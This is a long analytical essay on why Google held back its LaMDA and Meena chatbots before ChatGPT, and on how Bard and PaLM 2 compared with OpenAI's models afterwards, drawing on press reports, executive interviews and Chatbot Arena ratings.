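ChatGPT was probably the better general assistant in November 2022, with its largest advantage probably in writing, editing and programming. LaMDA may have been as good at casual conversation, which is what Google built it for. Flan-PaLM is harder to compare with ChatGPT. It followed instructions well enough to come close to GPT-4 on the theory-of-mind test, and its base model was as strong as ChatGPT's, but Google had not used RLHF on it. Of Google's models, it probably needed the least work to rival ChatGPT.

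## Why did Google keep its chatbots from the public?

From 2020 onwards, Google executives repeatedly refused researchers' requests to let outsiders use Meena or LaMDA. The Wall Street Journal reported most of these decisions in March 2023, and Fox Business republished its report in full as *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*. The reporters relied mostly on unnamed sources. Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, the two researchers at the centre of the story, declined interviews, and Google answered through a spokesman. The refusals are therefore better documented than the reasons for them, and the people who have since explained those reasons disagree.

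### Refusals and departures, 2018 to 2021

Google was interested in chatbots before it built Meena. In 2013 its co-founder Larry Page hired Ray Kurzweil, a computer scientist known for predicting that machines would surpass human intelligence. Kurzweil began work on several chatbots, including Danielle, which he based on a novel he was writing.

The rules that Google later applied to Meena date from 2018. That year, employees objected to Project Maven, a contract with the US Defense Department for AI that could identify and track potential drone targets. Google dropped the project and promised not to use its AI in weapons. Pichai also announced seven AI principles meant to limit the spread of unfairly biased technology. The principles required AI tools to be accountable to people and "built and tested for safety".

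De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, began his chatbot as a side project at about the same time. Some colleagues worried about what such a program might say in public, because Microsoft had recently had a well-known failure with its chatbot Tay. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016 and had to withdraw it after users goaded it into supporting Hitler, which took them less than 24 hours, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

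When Google published the Meena paper in January 2020, the team behind it wanted to release the chatbot, at least in a limited way, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. Google's leaders rejected the proposal. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020, told the Journal it was because Meena did not meet Google's AI principles on safety and fairness. The Google spokesman said only that the chatbot had gone through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases for various reasons over the years.

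Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, then joined the project, and the team renamed it LaMDA. He and De Freitas told colleagues that chatbots like theirs would revolutionise internet search. They asked Google to give outside researchers access to LaMDA and looked for ways to put it into Google Assistant, the voice helper that more than 500 million people used every month to check the weather or schedule appointments. The Assistant team began experiments in which LaMDA answered user questions, but executives would not release the chatbot, even as a public demonstration.

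Late in 2020, Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher at Google, said the company had fired her for refusing to retract a paper on the risks of this kind of model and then complaining about it in an email to colleagues. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. The dispute probably came too late to explain the first refusal, since Nemade had worked on the chatbot only until that year. But it made LaMDA more awkward to release, because critics could say that Google had pushed out someone who had warned about the risks. Jeff Dean, then Google's head of research, tried to show that the company still took responsible development seriously, and in May 2021 Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group.

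A week after that promise, Pichai showed LaMDA to the public for the first time at Google's annual conference. The audience saw two prerecorded conversations in which the model answered questions as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper airplane. People briefed on the event told the Journal that researchers had prepared the conversations only days before, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. Prerecording them avoided the risk of the model making a mistake on stage, but the rush may also explain why Google did it.

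De Freitas and Shazeer were by then preparing to leave. Pichai personally asked them to stay and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies that November. Its chatbots play characters such as Socrates. In a video interview posted in January 2023, Shazeer said they had decided they would "probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup".

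### From Lemoine's claim to the December meeting

Google's position softened a little in 2022. Elizabeth Reid, its vice president of search, told the Journal that since early that year the company had run internal demonstrations of search products that included answers from models like LaMDA. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, the company also considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May conference. Lemoine had concluded from his conversations with the model that it was sentient, and he said Google dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside the company.

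Lemoine is the only source the Journal names for that plan, and he says his own claims changed Google's mind. Google did bring LaMDA to the conference, but in the narrow demonstrations of AI Test Kitchen. This app may have been the release Lemoine had heard about, or what was left of a more ambitious one.

In June, Lemoine publicly claimed that LaMDA could think and feel like a child of seven to nine. Google put him on leave, then fired him in July for violating its security policies. When an interviewer raised the claims in September, Pichai said there was "a long way to go" (Fortune, *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says broken Google voice assistant proves that A.I. isn't sentient*, 2022).

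Google opened AI Test Kitchen to small groups of outsiders in August, a real change from its refusal to let even researchers use Meena. But the app's set scenarios limited both what LaMDA could say and what uses people could discover for it.

In early November, four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, explained the company's caution to O'Brien. The question was about generative AI in general, including image generators. Ghahramani said Google would not let people "produce stuff en masse without any controls" and that he did not think it would be responsible for Google to be "the people driving that". He also admitted that the excitement over other companies' products was "a little bit annoying sometimes", because Google had developed much of the technology.

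About a week after ChatGPT's release, employees asked about it at a company-wide meeting, in an exchange that CNBC reported and other outlets repeated. According to Entrepreneur, one employee asked whether ChatGPT was a "missed opportunity for Google", given how long the company had had LaMDA. Dean replied that Google had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. BGR's *Google Won't Risk Its Reputation To Launch A ChatGPT Rival* summarises the executives' position as being that Google had similar capabilities but would face worse consequences if something went wrong. Dean added that Google wanted language models to be more prominent in its products, "rather than under the covers, which is where we've been using them to date".

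### Safety and fairness rules

If Nemade remembers correctly, Google's leaders cited safety when they turned Meena down. They cited it again when they refused at least one later request. Ghahramani also cited it before ChatGPT existed, so Google did not invent this reason afterwards to excuse falling behind.

Google also had reason to be concerned, because its own testers had kept finding harmful replies from LaMDA. Robin Sloan, the novelist who had found Google's writing tool disappointing, still told O'Brien that he believed Google was being "thoughtful and cautious".

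Google's principles required a tool to be "built and tested for safety" but did not define how safe it had to be, so executives could apply the rule as strictly as they liked. They also refused to give outside researchers access to LaMDA, although these researchers could have found its faults with little risk to the public. OpenAI had worried that GPT-2 could produce large amounts of deceptive, biased or abusive text, and it responded by letting researchers use the model first. Google could have addressed its safety concerns the same way.

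### Fear for Google's reputation

A harmful reply would also have embarrassed Google, and that risk better explains why OpenAI released a chatbot when Google did not. The two companies' chatbots had many of the same faults, but only Google had a trusted search engine whose reputation a scandal could damage.

A simple calculation shows how this could lead two companies to opposite decisions about the same chatbot. Let V be the value a company expects from a release, p the chance of a scandal, and L what the scandal would cost. The company gains on average if

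V > p × L

Suppose releasing a chatbot is worth $1 billion to either of two companies and carries a 10% chance of a scandal. A startup that would lose $1 billion in a scandal has an expected loss of $100 million, so it should release the chatbot. A larger company that would lose $50 billion has an expected loss of $5 billion, so it should wait. These figures are invented, but they show that the larger company can have more reason to wait even if its chatbot is just as good and it is no more scrupulous.

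Current and former employees told the Journal that the disputes over AI had left executives worried that a public demonstration could hurt Google's reputation and its search advertising business. In September 2024, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin called the company "too timid to deploy" its language models, according to Benzinga's *Google Co-Founder Sergey Brin Admits Company Was 'Too Timid'*. A year later, at Stanford University, he said Google had been "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things" (Brin, 2025, *Google Origins and AI Futures*).

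Brin was criticising his own company, which makes him more believable than an executive who praises its caution. But he may not have seen the decisions firsthand. His interviewer described him as "back at Google" to work on AI, and he spoke about the company's attitude since 2017 without mentioning any particular refusal.

Google's fear of releasing a flawed chatbot was reasonable, but executives who had Microsoft's chatbot Tay in mind may have overestimated the damage to Google's reputation, at least once the public had got used to chatbots making mistakes. In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its search engine, Bing. Users soon reported wrong answers and disturbing conversations. Microsoft limited the length of chats but kept the chatbot running, and its reputation survived. Google had also made the opposite mistake of releasing a product too early.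 Brin told Stanford students that he had brought Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, to market before it was polished or cheap enough, and that rising expectations then left no time to fix it.

### Factual errors

The fullest account of how Google's leaders saw the chatbots comes from Dean, who spoke to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel around the end of 2024 in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Dean recalled that many employees stuck at home during the pandemic chatted with Meena over lunch because it was good company. But Google judged the models as a search company would. Search should ideally give the right answer every time, and the models, he said, were "not near that bar". They also said offensive things, and Google had to work on that before it was comfortable releasing them.

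Other evidence supports Dean on the errors. Even when LaMDA could search, Google's raters could not trace its claims to a source in about 27% of the replies that made claims about the world. People who had used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Reid compared such models to a child who thinks it has to answer and so makes up something plausible. Google was training its models to reply that they did not know when they lacked an answer. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported in February that John Hennessy and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, who both had positions with Google, thought chatbots still needed a lot of work to be safe and efficient. Both had an obvious interest in saying so while Google was behind, but they were also experienced engineers.

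Errors can explain why Google did not put LaMDA into its search results, but they are a weaker reason for refusing to release a separate demonstration with a warning, which is roughly what OpenAI released. Google also lowered its standard within months. It told the Journal that it often reassesses the conditions for releasing products, and that because there was now so much excitement, it wanted testers to have its chatbot Bard even though it wasn't perfect. Bard was based partly on LaMDA, and Google's February preview contained factual mistakes. Google said LaMDA had improved somewhat by then, but a standard it could change so quickly was partly a matter of choice.

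### The threat to search advertising

Alphabet had revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022, most of it from search advertising. A chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to look at a page of links and adverts. Google may therefore have delayed LaMDA to protect this revenue.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and later worked at Google, called LaMDA "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT" in a podcast interview reported in ITPro's *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'*. He said that he and others were "desperate to try and ship it", but estimated that about half the people at Google were "brutal skeptics" who said LaMDA would never be safe, would always invent things and would undermine the search business. He said the other half saw it as the future of search.

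Suleyman says that people inside Google raised the threat to search, but he lists it together with safety and errors. He doesn't say that it decided the matter or name anyone who used it to block a release. He also had reasons to make Google look slow, because he had left to start his own AI company, Inflection, and was running Microsoft's AI business when he gave the interview. ITPro is inconsistent about when he left, reporting both that he was still at Google when ChatGPT came out and that he had co-founded Inflection several months earlier. If the second is right, he wasn't there for Google's decisions just before ChatGPT.

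The Journal's sources also mention the advertising business, but their worry could mean two things. If LaMDA embarrassed Google, people might trust its search results less and leave, and advertisers would follow. Or LaMDA might work so well that people stopped searching. Google would have been suppressing a good product only in the second case. The sources described "risks" from public demonstrations, which sounds more like the first.

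Google's dependence on other websites gave it another commercial reason to hesitate. A chatbot can condense many web pages into one paragraph, and publishers who already resented Google would lose visitors. According to a person familiar with the matter, executives said internally that generative AI in search must avoid upsetting website owners, partly by including links to sources. This concern also applied mainly to search and less to a separate chatbot.

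A wish to protect advertising doesn't explain Google's earliest refusals well, because giving a few hundred researchers access to Meena would not have reduced search traffic. Withholding chatbots was also a poor way to protect advertising in the long term. Google had published the Transformer and OpenAI was already selling access to GPT-3, so another company could release a chatbot whatever Google did. The strategy would have made sense only if executives thought no rival was close to a product people would prefer to Google Search. Still, a company under scrutiny for its power over search would be unlikely to admit that it was protecting advertising, so the executives' silence is weak evidence against that motive.

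### The cost of running a chatbot

Running a large language model costs much more than an ordinary search, and LaMDA cost even more because it wrote several replies and picked one. Dexter Thillien said ChatGPT cost too much per query to threaten Google's search business, but he was talking about OpenAI's product after its release. In the accounts above, Pichai, Dean, Brin and Shazeer do not name cost as a reason for holding LaMDA back.

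Cost matters more for a large release than a small one. Jonathan Levin, the president of Stanford, said during Brin's 2025 talk that Google handles 10 million searches a minute, or about 5.3 trillion a year. If a chatbot added one cent to the cost of each, an invented but not absurd figure, Google would pay about $53 billion a year, nearly a fifth of Alphabet's 2022 revenue. Google had fewer searches in 2022, but the cost would still have been enormous. A demonstration for a million people who each sent ten messages a day, at one cent a message, would cost about $37 million a year, little more than an hour of Alphabet's revenue.

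Google could also have limited the number of users, as it did with AI Test Kitchen, or used a smaller model. It had its own chips and data centres, and its engineers had made slow language software practical before. Dean told Patel about a translation system that won a competition in 2007 but took 12 hours to translate a sentence. He worked with the team for two or three months, and they cut the time to about a tenth of a second. That system did not use a neural network, so the same methods would not have worked on LaMDA. Still, cost had not stopped Google when it wanted to launch something. I don't think cost explains the refusals, though it would have been a serious obstacle to offering a chatbot to every Google user.

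### Missing what people would use it for

Dean told Patel that Google "didn't quite appreciate" how useful chatbots would be for things people would never ask a search engine. His examples were drafting a note to a vet and summarising text. Neither task needs perfect factual accuracy, because the user supplies most of the information and can judge the result. LaMDA's errors would have mattered less if Google had been thinking about those uses.

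De Freitas and Shazeer had been telling colleagues about the technology's potential for years, and Suleyman's account suggests that many others at Google agreed. But they mainly predicted a new way of searching and a better conversation partner. Google had designed Meena for conversation, and employees used it as company at lunch. Google had tuned LaMDA for conversation too, so LaMDA's internal trials were unlikely to reveal the demand for writing help that OpenAI could see in its customers' prompts.

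Brin said at Stanford that when Google published the Transformer in 2017, it did not take the work seriously enough and did not necessarily invest in scaling up the computing power behind it. He credited OpenAI with "a super smart insight" for pursuing the idea, and said some of the people who did so had come from Google. He later said that Google had underinvested "for a number of years".

Shazeer told Patel that Google Brain had shared out its chips from the bottom up, giving each researcher a credit that they could pool with others. He liked the system because it encouraged people to drop ideas that weren't working. But he also said that Google's later, more centralised Gemini project had led to more collaboration, and that it was now less common for five groups to build the same thing. Before 2023, then, researchers who wanted a very large share of the chips for one chatbot had to persuade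 their colleagues to give up theirs. This made a big assistant project harder but not impossible, since Google could still concentrate its computing power when it chose to, as it did for PaLM.

When Patel asked whether Google regretted publishing the Transformer, Shazeer said that "probably we did need to see the size of the opportunity", often through what other companies were doing. His answer was about publication, but it also applies to LaMDA's release. Google's leaders seem to have set V too low in the earlier formula. If they had expected a release to be worth $20 billion rather than $1 billion, an expected loss of $5 billion would not have stopped them.

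### Pichai's later accounts

Pichai has since put more weight on the product being unfinished. He discussed the subject with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive, at the company's Dreamforce conference on 16 October 2025 (Salesforce, *Dreamforce 2025 Live Blog*, 2025). NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes him as saying that Google's chatbot "still had a lot of issues at that time" and that the company had not got it to a level where people "would have been okay with Google putting out that product". He thought Google would probably have launched it within months.

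He gave two reasons in that answer, that the chatbot had faults and that the public would forgive them less easily in a Google product. He also said he was excited when ChatGPT came out because he "knew the window had shifted". I think he meant that once people had accepted an unreliable chatbot from OpenAI, they would accept one from Google, which lowers the L in the formula even if the chatbot doesn't improve.

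In April 2026, Pichai discussed the subject again on *Cheeky Pint*, the podcast of John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai Defends Google's AI Strategy, Says Product Safety Prioritised Over Speed* paraphrases him as saying that the internal chatbots sometimes gave inconsistent or risky answers and had not had enough RLHF. It also reports that he called the delay a "deliberate, strategic decision" and not a sign that Google's researchers lacked ability.

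The point about RLHF agrees with the technical record. Google had not used the method on LaMDA or Flan-PaLM, although DeepMind's work on Sparrow had made it available within Alphabet. It is hard to describe the delay as simply a decision to wait for quality, because Google's published work shows no effort before ChatGPT to collect the human rankings needed to train LaMDA or PaLM with RLHF.

Pichai's use of the Lemoine affair has also changed. In September 2022, when the claim that Google's chatbot was sentient was an embarrassment, he stressed how far the technology had to go. On the podcast in 2026, he described the system Lemoine had talked to as "an early version of ChatGPT", according to The Mainstream's *Sundar Pichai says Google built chatbot tech before ChatGPT but delayed launch*. The two statements are compatible, since a model can be far from sentient and still resemble ChatGPT,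 but each suited Google at the time. In 2026 he was explaining to investors and technologists why Google should spend huge sums on AI infrastructure, which PPC Land's *Sundar Pichai's candid take on AI, search latency and Google's $180bn bet* describes as a large part of the same conversation.

### Was there a finished product to hold back?

The speakers' interests affect how they describe LaMDA. Someone who wants to show that Google invented the technology first will make it sound finished, and someone defending the delay will stress its faults. The table lists when each person spoke and what they had to gain.

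| Speaker | When they spoke | What they might gain | How finished the chatbot sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemade | 2023, about events up to 2020 | Little that is obvious, as he had left Google | Unsafe by Google's rules |
| Ghahramani | November 2022, before ChatGPT | Makes a cautious company look responsible | Lacking controls |
| Dean and Pichai | December 2022, a week after ChatGPT | Reassures staff that Google is not behind | Comparable to ChatGPT, but risky under Google's name |
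| Brin | 2024 and 2025 | Credits Google with the invention, at the cost of its judgement | Good enough to show people, but short of investment |
| Dean | Around the end of 2024 | Defends a path he helped to choose | Too inaccurate for search, though useful for other tasks |
| Pichai | 2025 and 2026 | Presents a lost lead as patience | Some months from ready |
| Suleyman | After joining Microsoft in 2024 | Makes a competitor look slow | Ready to ship |

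Nearly all of these accounts come from after ChatGPT, when it was clear that people wanted such a product and would tolerate its mistakes. Dean's account from late 2024 seems to me the most useful, because he admits an error of judgement and gives details that fit the published tests. He took part in the decisions, so he has a motive to defend them but also knows what they were about.

The evidence from before ChatGPT is thinner, and it suggests that Google was worried about safety and its reputation. Google's leaders cited safety in 2020, Ghahramani cited responsibility in 2022, and Google built AI Test Kitchen around preventing harmful or off-topic replies. The refusal to let even outside researchers try Meena is the hardest decision to explain any other way, because giving them access would have cost little and threatened no revenue, and researchers would have expected errors.

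The explanations also fit together. Google's leaders saw a conversation partner that sometimes said false or offensive things. They thought a public failure would do great harm and a public success would bring little benefit, so they neither released it nor spent much on making it a general assistant. Suleyman and De Freitas's frustration is understandable, since LaMDA was good enough to demonstrate. But Google had not yet built the assistant that people wanted from December 2022, one that could draft, edit and write code on request, although it had the means to do so.

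## How quickly did Google answer ChatGPT, and what does that show?

Google's reaction to ChatGPT is a test of Suleyman's claim that LaMDA was "ChatGPT before ChatGPT". If Google had a finished equivalent in November 2022, it could have released it within weeks of seeing the demand, and users should have liked it about as much as ChatGPT. Google announced Bard 68 days after ChatGPT's release and opened it to the public after 111 days. Most users who compared the two preferred ChatGPT. But the first Bard used a small model, so its faults are a poor guide to Google's best work.

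### The code red

Google's management had declared a "code red" by 22 December, about two weeks after Dean defended the company's caution to staff, according to a New York Times report summarised in SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (2022). 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT* quotes the Times as writing that Pichai had "upended the work of numerous groups inside the company". Google was moving teams onto new AI products until a conference expected in May. The World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* adds that Google planned to unveil 20 new AI products in 2023 and demonstrate a version of its search engine with chatbot features.

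Pichai later said he had not called a code red himself, though others might have used the phrase in emails. He did say he was asking teams "to move with urgency", The Decoder reported.

Google gave its AI team 100 days to build a competitor to ChatGPT, according to Quartz's summary of a Wired report based on interviews with more than 50 current and former Google employees. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president who worked on the chatbot, said the company wanted "quality over speed, but fast". A company with a finished product would still need time to test it and find enough computers to run it, but it would not need to build it.

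At the end of January, two months after ChatGPT's launch, CNBC reported that Google had told the LaMDA team in a memo to put a response to ChatGPT ahead of every other project. The memo also warned the team not to attend unrelated meetings, according to Engadget's *Google's experimental ChatGPT rivals include a search bot*. Staff were testing Apprentice Bard, a chatbot that ran on LaMDA and looked much like ChatGPT. Its search feature let it answer questions about recent events, which ChatGPT could not do. Gizmodo noted that LaMDA also solved a maths riddle that ChatGPT got wrong, based on company documents CNBC had seen. One riddle is weak evidence, but the search feature was a real advantage, and Google had described it in the LaMDA paper a year earlier.

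The table gives the main events of the following year.

| Date | Event | Days after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2022 | The press has reported Google's code red | 22 |
| 6 February 2023 | Google announces Bard and opens it to selected testers | 68 |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI announces GPT-4 | 104 |
| 21 March 2023 | Google opens Bard to sign-ups in the US and UK | 111 |
| 20 April 2023 | Google merges Google Brain with DeepMind | 141 |
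| 10 May 2023 | Google announces PaLM 2, which now runs Bard | 161 |
| 6 December 2023 | Google announces Gemini | 371 |

### Bard's launch

Microsoft increased the pressure on Google in January by investing $10 billion in OpenAI, Fortune reported in *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play* (Bove, 2023). On 6 February, Pichai introduced Bard as an "experimental conversational AI service" in *An important next step on our AI journey* (2023). Google gave it to "trusted testers" first and promised a public version within weeks.

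Bard ran on what Pichai called a lightweight version of LaMDA. He wrote that this "much smaller model" needed significantly less computing power, so Google could serve more users and collect more feedback. He did not give its size. The smallest LaMDA had done much worse than the largest on groundedness, so Google was probably accepting more factual errors by choosing a small model.

A promotional video for the launch contained an error. In it, a user asked which discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about, and Bard answered that the telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside our solar system. A telescope in Chile took the first such picture in 2004, 17 years before James Webb launched. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, just before a Google event in Paris to present Bard. Alphabet's shares fell by nearly 8% that day (Bove, 2023,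 *A robot's $100 billion error*). Hsiao later called the error "an innocent mistake".

The fall gives some idea of the size of L, the cost of a scandal in the earlier formula. Google's loss of about $100 billion in market value coincided with a single mistaken sentence about a telescope. However, investors may have reacted less to the error than to the impression that Google was behind, since Microsoft had just shown its own AI-powered search engine. A polished demonstration from Google might have reassured them. Google also kept going, so it could evidently bear the loss.

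Pichai then asked employees to spend two to four hours each testing Bard to help improve it, CMSWire reported from a leaked memo. This quickly gave Google requests and complaints to work with, but employees are not typical users. OpenAI had been collecting requests from paying customers for two years.

At a company meeting on 2 March, one Google employee called the launch of Bard "a knee-jerk reaction without a strategy", and another asked what had gone wrong with the "demoralizing" first demonstration, according to Mollman (2023), in *Google’s head of ChatGPT rival Bard reassures employees*. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Bard had not launched and was still a test. He insisted that "Bard is not search" but a creative companion, although he admitted that Google could not stop people from using it as a search engine.

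That description was new for Google. Three months of ChatGPT had shown the company what people would do with a chatbot.

When Google opened Bard to the public, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) suggested using it to plan reading goals, explain quantum physics or outline a blog post. Hsiao and Collins warned that Bard could state false information confidently, and gave an example in which it got a houseplant's scientific name wrong. Google limited the number of exchanges in each conversation. Bard often showed several drafts of an answer and let the user pick one, which could also give Google a record of which answers people preferred.

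Bard could not yet help with programming. Hsiao and Collins listed coding among the abilities Google planned to add, while ChatGPT had written code since its launch. This gap is one of the clearest signs that Google had no equivalent product ready, and it is consistent with PaLM's weak coding scores.

### From LaMDA to PaLM 2 and Gemini

Soon after Bard opened, Pichai compared it on a New York Times podcast to a "souped-up Civic" racing against more powerful cars. He said Google had wanted to start cautiously, learn what people asked and then improve the product, much as OpenAI had done. The Decoder points out that cost was also a reason, since a small model is cheaper to run and Google might face hundreds of millions of queries a day.

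Pichai added, "We clearly have more capable models." PaLM had matched GPT-3.5 on many tests, which supports his claim. Google moved Bard to some of its PaLM models when the podcast came out, and Krawczyk said the update improved Bard's reasoning on multi-step maths and language problems. If Google could make the change so soon, it already had a much better base model than the one it chose for the launch.

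In May, Google announced that Bard had moved again, to PaLM 2. Google's *What’s ahead for Bard* called PaLM 2 "a far more capable large language model" and credited it with Bard's new skills in advanced maths, reasoning and coding. Coding had already become one of the most popular uses of Bard within weeks of its arrival.

Gemini followed in December. Quartz reports that it beat ChatGPT on most industry benchmarks, but the article does not say who ran the tests. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 sixteen months earlier and had kept improving its models while Google caught up. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a ranking published the day after Gemini's announcement, rated OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4-Turbo, at 1217 and the June version of GPT-4 at 1153.

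### How PaLM 2 compared with OpenAI's models

Chatbot Arena is a website run in 2023 by LMSYS, a research group centred on the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type any request they like and two unnamed models answer it. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then learns which models they were. After each vote the winner's rating goes up and the loser's goes down, with bigger changes for surprising results. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, the system expects model A to win with this probability:

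P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time. Only the gaps between ratings matter.

LMSYS added a chat-tuned version of PaLM 2 to its leaderboard in May 2023 (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)*, 2023). The table below gives the ratings as of 19 June from LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). The third column applies the formula to each model's lead over PaLM 2. The last column gives a score out of ten on MT-bench, a set of two-part questions whose answers LMSYS had GPT-4 mark.

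| Model | Arena rating | Expected wins against PaLM 2 chat | MT-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 1227 | 75% | 8.99 |
| Claude-v1 (Anthropic) | 1178 | 69% | 7.90 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (OpenAI) | 1130 | 63% | 7.94 |
| Vicuna-13B (LMSYS) | 1061 | 53% | 6.39 |
| PaLM 2 chat (Google) | 1038 | – | 6.40 |

OpenAI sold GPT-3.5-turbo to developers as the model behind ChatGPT. More than six months after ChatGPT came out, people still preferred GPT-3.5-turbo's answers to those of Google's new model almost two times out of three. Using GPT-4 to mark the MT-bench answers may have favoured OpenAI's style, but human voters ranked the models in nearly the same order.

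PaLM 2 ranked about level with Vicuna, a model that LMSYS had made cheaply by fine-tuning an open 13-billion-parameter model from Meta on conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. Arena, which now runs the ranking, recorded a gap of only 12 points between the two in May, after PaLM 2 had taken part in about 1,800 contests. With that many contests, chance alone could move a rating by about 16 points either way. Google had far more money and compute than LMSYS, but Vicuna had learned from answers to the requests that ordinary users were making. The result fits the earlier evidence that Google lacked this kind of data.

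PaLM 2 did better than its rating predicted against the four strongest chatbots and worse against weak ones, and it won 53% of its contests with Vicuna despite ranking below it. A single rating therefore describes PaLM 2 less well than it does most of the other chatbots. By 8 November, PaLM 2's rating had fallen to 996 in a table on Hugging Face (2023), a site where developers share models. The smallest chat version of Meta's Llama 2 was slightly higher, at 1008. The fall doesn't necessarily mean that PaLM 2 got worse, because ratings depend on which other models are taking part, and many stronger ones had joined.

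PaLM 2 did better on a test of factual knowledge. In *GPT-Fathom*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared OpenAI's models with rivals on more than 20 tests, using the same settings for each model they ran. In one test, Natural Questions, the models had to answer questions that people had typed into Google, from memory and after seeing one example. GPT-3.5-turbo got 39.6% right, GPT-4 got 48.4%, and the largest version of PaLM 2 got 37.5%. Zheng and colleagues put the PaLM 2 figure in brackets, apparently because it came from Google and not from their own test.

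On this test, PaLM 2 was close to GPT-3.5 and 11 points behind GPT-4. It did much worse in the votes, possibly because Google had not tuned it as well for conversation. The comparison isn't exact, because the version in Chatbot Arena may have been smaller than the one in GPT-Fathom. Neither version was Bard itself, which could also search the web.

### What changed inside Google

In response to ChatGPT, Google brought together the teams behind PaLM and Sparrow. In April 2023, it merged Google Brain with DeepMind under DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and made Dean chief scientist. The AI commentator Louis Bouchard describes Google that spring as many companies working in parallel without talking to each other, and says the merger made its comeback possible. Gemini was the new organisation's first major language model. Page and Brin also became more involved.

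Google's standard for release changed even faster than its organisation. Less than five months after Ghahramani ruled out releasing generative AI without controls, members of the public could use Bard, with a warning and a limit on conversation length. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by The Decoder, Google also wanted to add generative AI within months to every service with more than a billion users. As of October 2023, it still offered AI-written search answers only in the United States, India and Japan, and only to people who had opted in.

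Google also became more secretive about its research. In February 2023, Dean told his staff to hold off on sharing their work with the outside world, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*. He had run his department like a university, and it had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Google's papers had helped competitors, most clearly the one that introduced the Transformer.

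The change also makes Google's progress harder to follow from outside. Until then, Google usually published papers on what its researchers had built within a few months of the work. After February 2023, a weak product or a missing paper is less reliable evidence of what Google had internally.

### What the speed of the response shows

The US Justice Department, which was suing Google for illegally dominating internet search, took Google's speed as evidence that the company had held its technology back. The department could strengthen its case by proving that Google had intentionally delayed progress. *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance* (Alba and Nylen, 2023) describes the department's argument that Google had long had the talent and technology for AI-generated search answers but feared for its monopoly, and that it released its tools quickly once Microsoft had joined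 the race.

Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, agreed in court that Google had kept the technology "behind the covers", and said it had done so because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity" while gradually developing it. Both sides had reasons to make Google sound well prepared. The government wanted to show that consumers had missed out, and Google wanted the delay to look like a principled choice. Google's executives were also playing down chatbots in court while the company told investors it was confident about AI.

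The government was right that Google had not started from nothing. Pre-training the largest LaMDA had taken nearly 58 days, so a company without a language model could hardly have built one, tuned it and announced a chatbot in 68 days. But a company with a strong model and an unfinished assistant could have moved just as fast. The quality of Google's product is therefore more useful than its timing for judging whether the assistant was already finished.

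The first Bard understates the quality of Google's base models, because Google built it on a small LaMDA when it already had PaLM. But Google's assistant in November 2022 was probably worse than the Bard it released in March 2023. By then, Google had made Bard its priority for weeks, asked its whole staff to test it and had ChatGPT as an example to follow.

One good objection to this is that Google might have had a better assistant that cost too much to offer to the public, such as the full LaMDA with its search tools and many candidate replies. That version would probably have made fewer factual errors than the first Bard. But Google had tuned it only for conversation, and cost doesn't explain why voters still preferred GPT-3.5-turbo to PaLM 2 that June. Google was selling PaLM 2 to developers by then, so it could afford to run the model.

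Some work on PaLM 2 probably began before ChatGPT came out, given how long such models take to plan and train, so the emergency may have had little effect on its base model. Google could most easily have improved the tuning in five months, but that still seems to have been PaLM 2's weakest part. Google therefore probably had no finished equivalent of ChatGPT in November 2022. It had a base model of about the same quality, and needed about four months to turn its research into a public chatbot and more than six to match ChatGPT in users' opinion.

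Google's position improved a great deal after that, although not smoothly. In February 2024, it had to withdraw Gemini's image generator for producing historically inaccurate pictures of people, and it did not restore the feature until August. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared his own "code red" over Gemini, Fortune (2025) reported. By May 2026, Google claimed 900 million regular users for Gemini, more than double the number a year earlier, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026). Google now competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for the best model, and public opinion about who is ahead changes with each release, according to Axios' *How Google plans to win the AI war* (2026). Google has more money and more ways to reach users than either company, but it still has a search business to defend.

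## How soon would the public have had such a chatbot without OpenAI?

Google opened Bard to the public 111 days after ChatGPT came out, but ChatGPT had given it an example to follow and prompted the code red that hurried its staff. Meta and a startup called Character.AI had already opened their own chatbots to the public by November 2022, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had one it had not released. How long people would have waited without ChatGPT depends on how close any of these chatbots came to what was new about it, a free chat window that would take almost any written request, from a cover letter to a computer program.

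### What Google and DeepMind had planned

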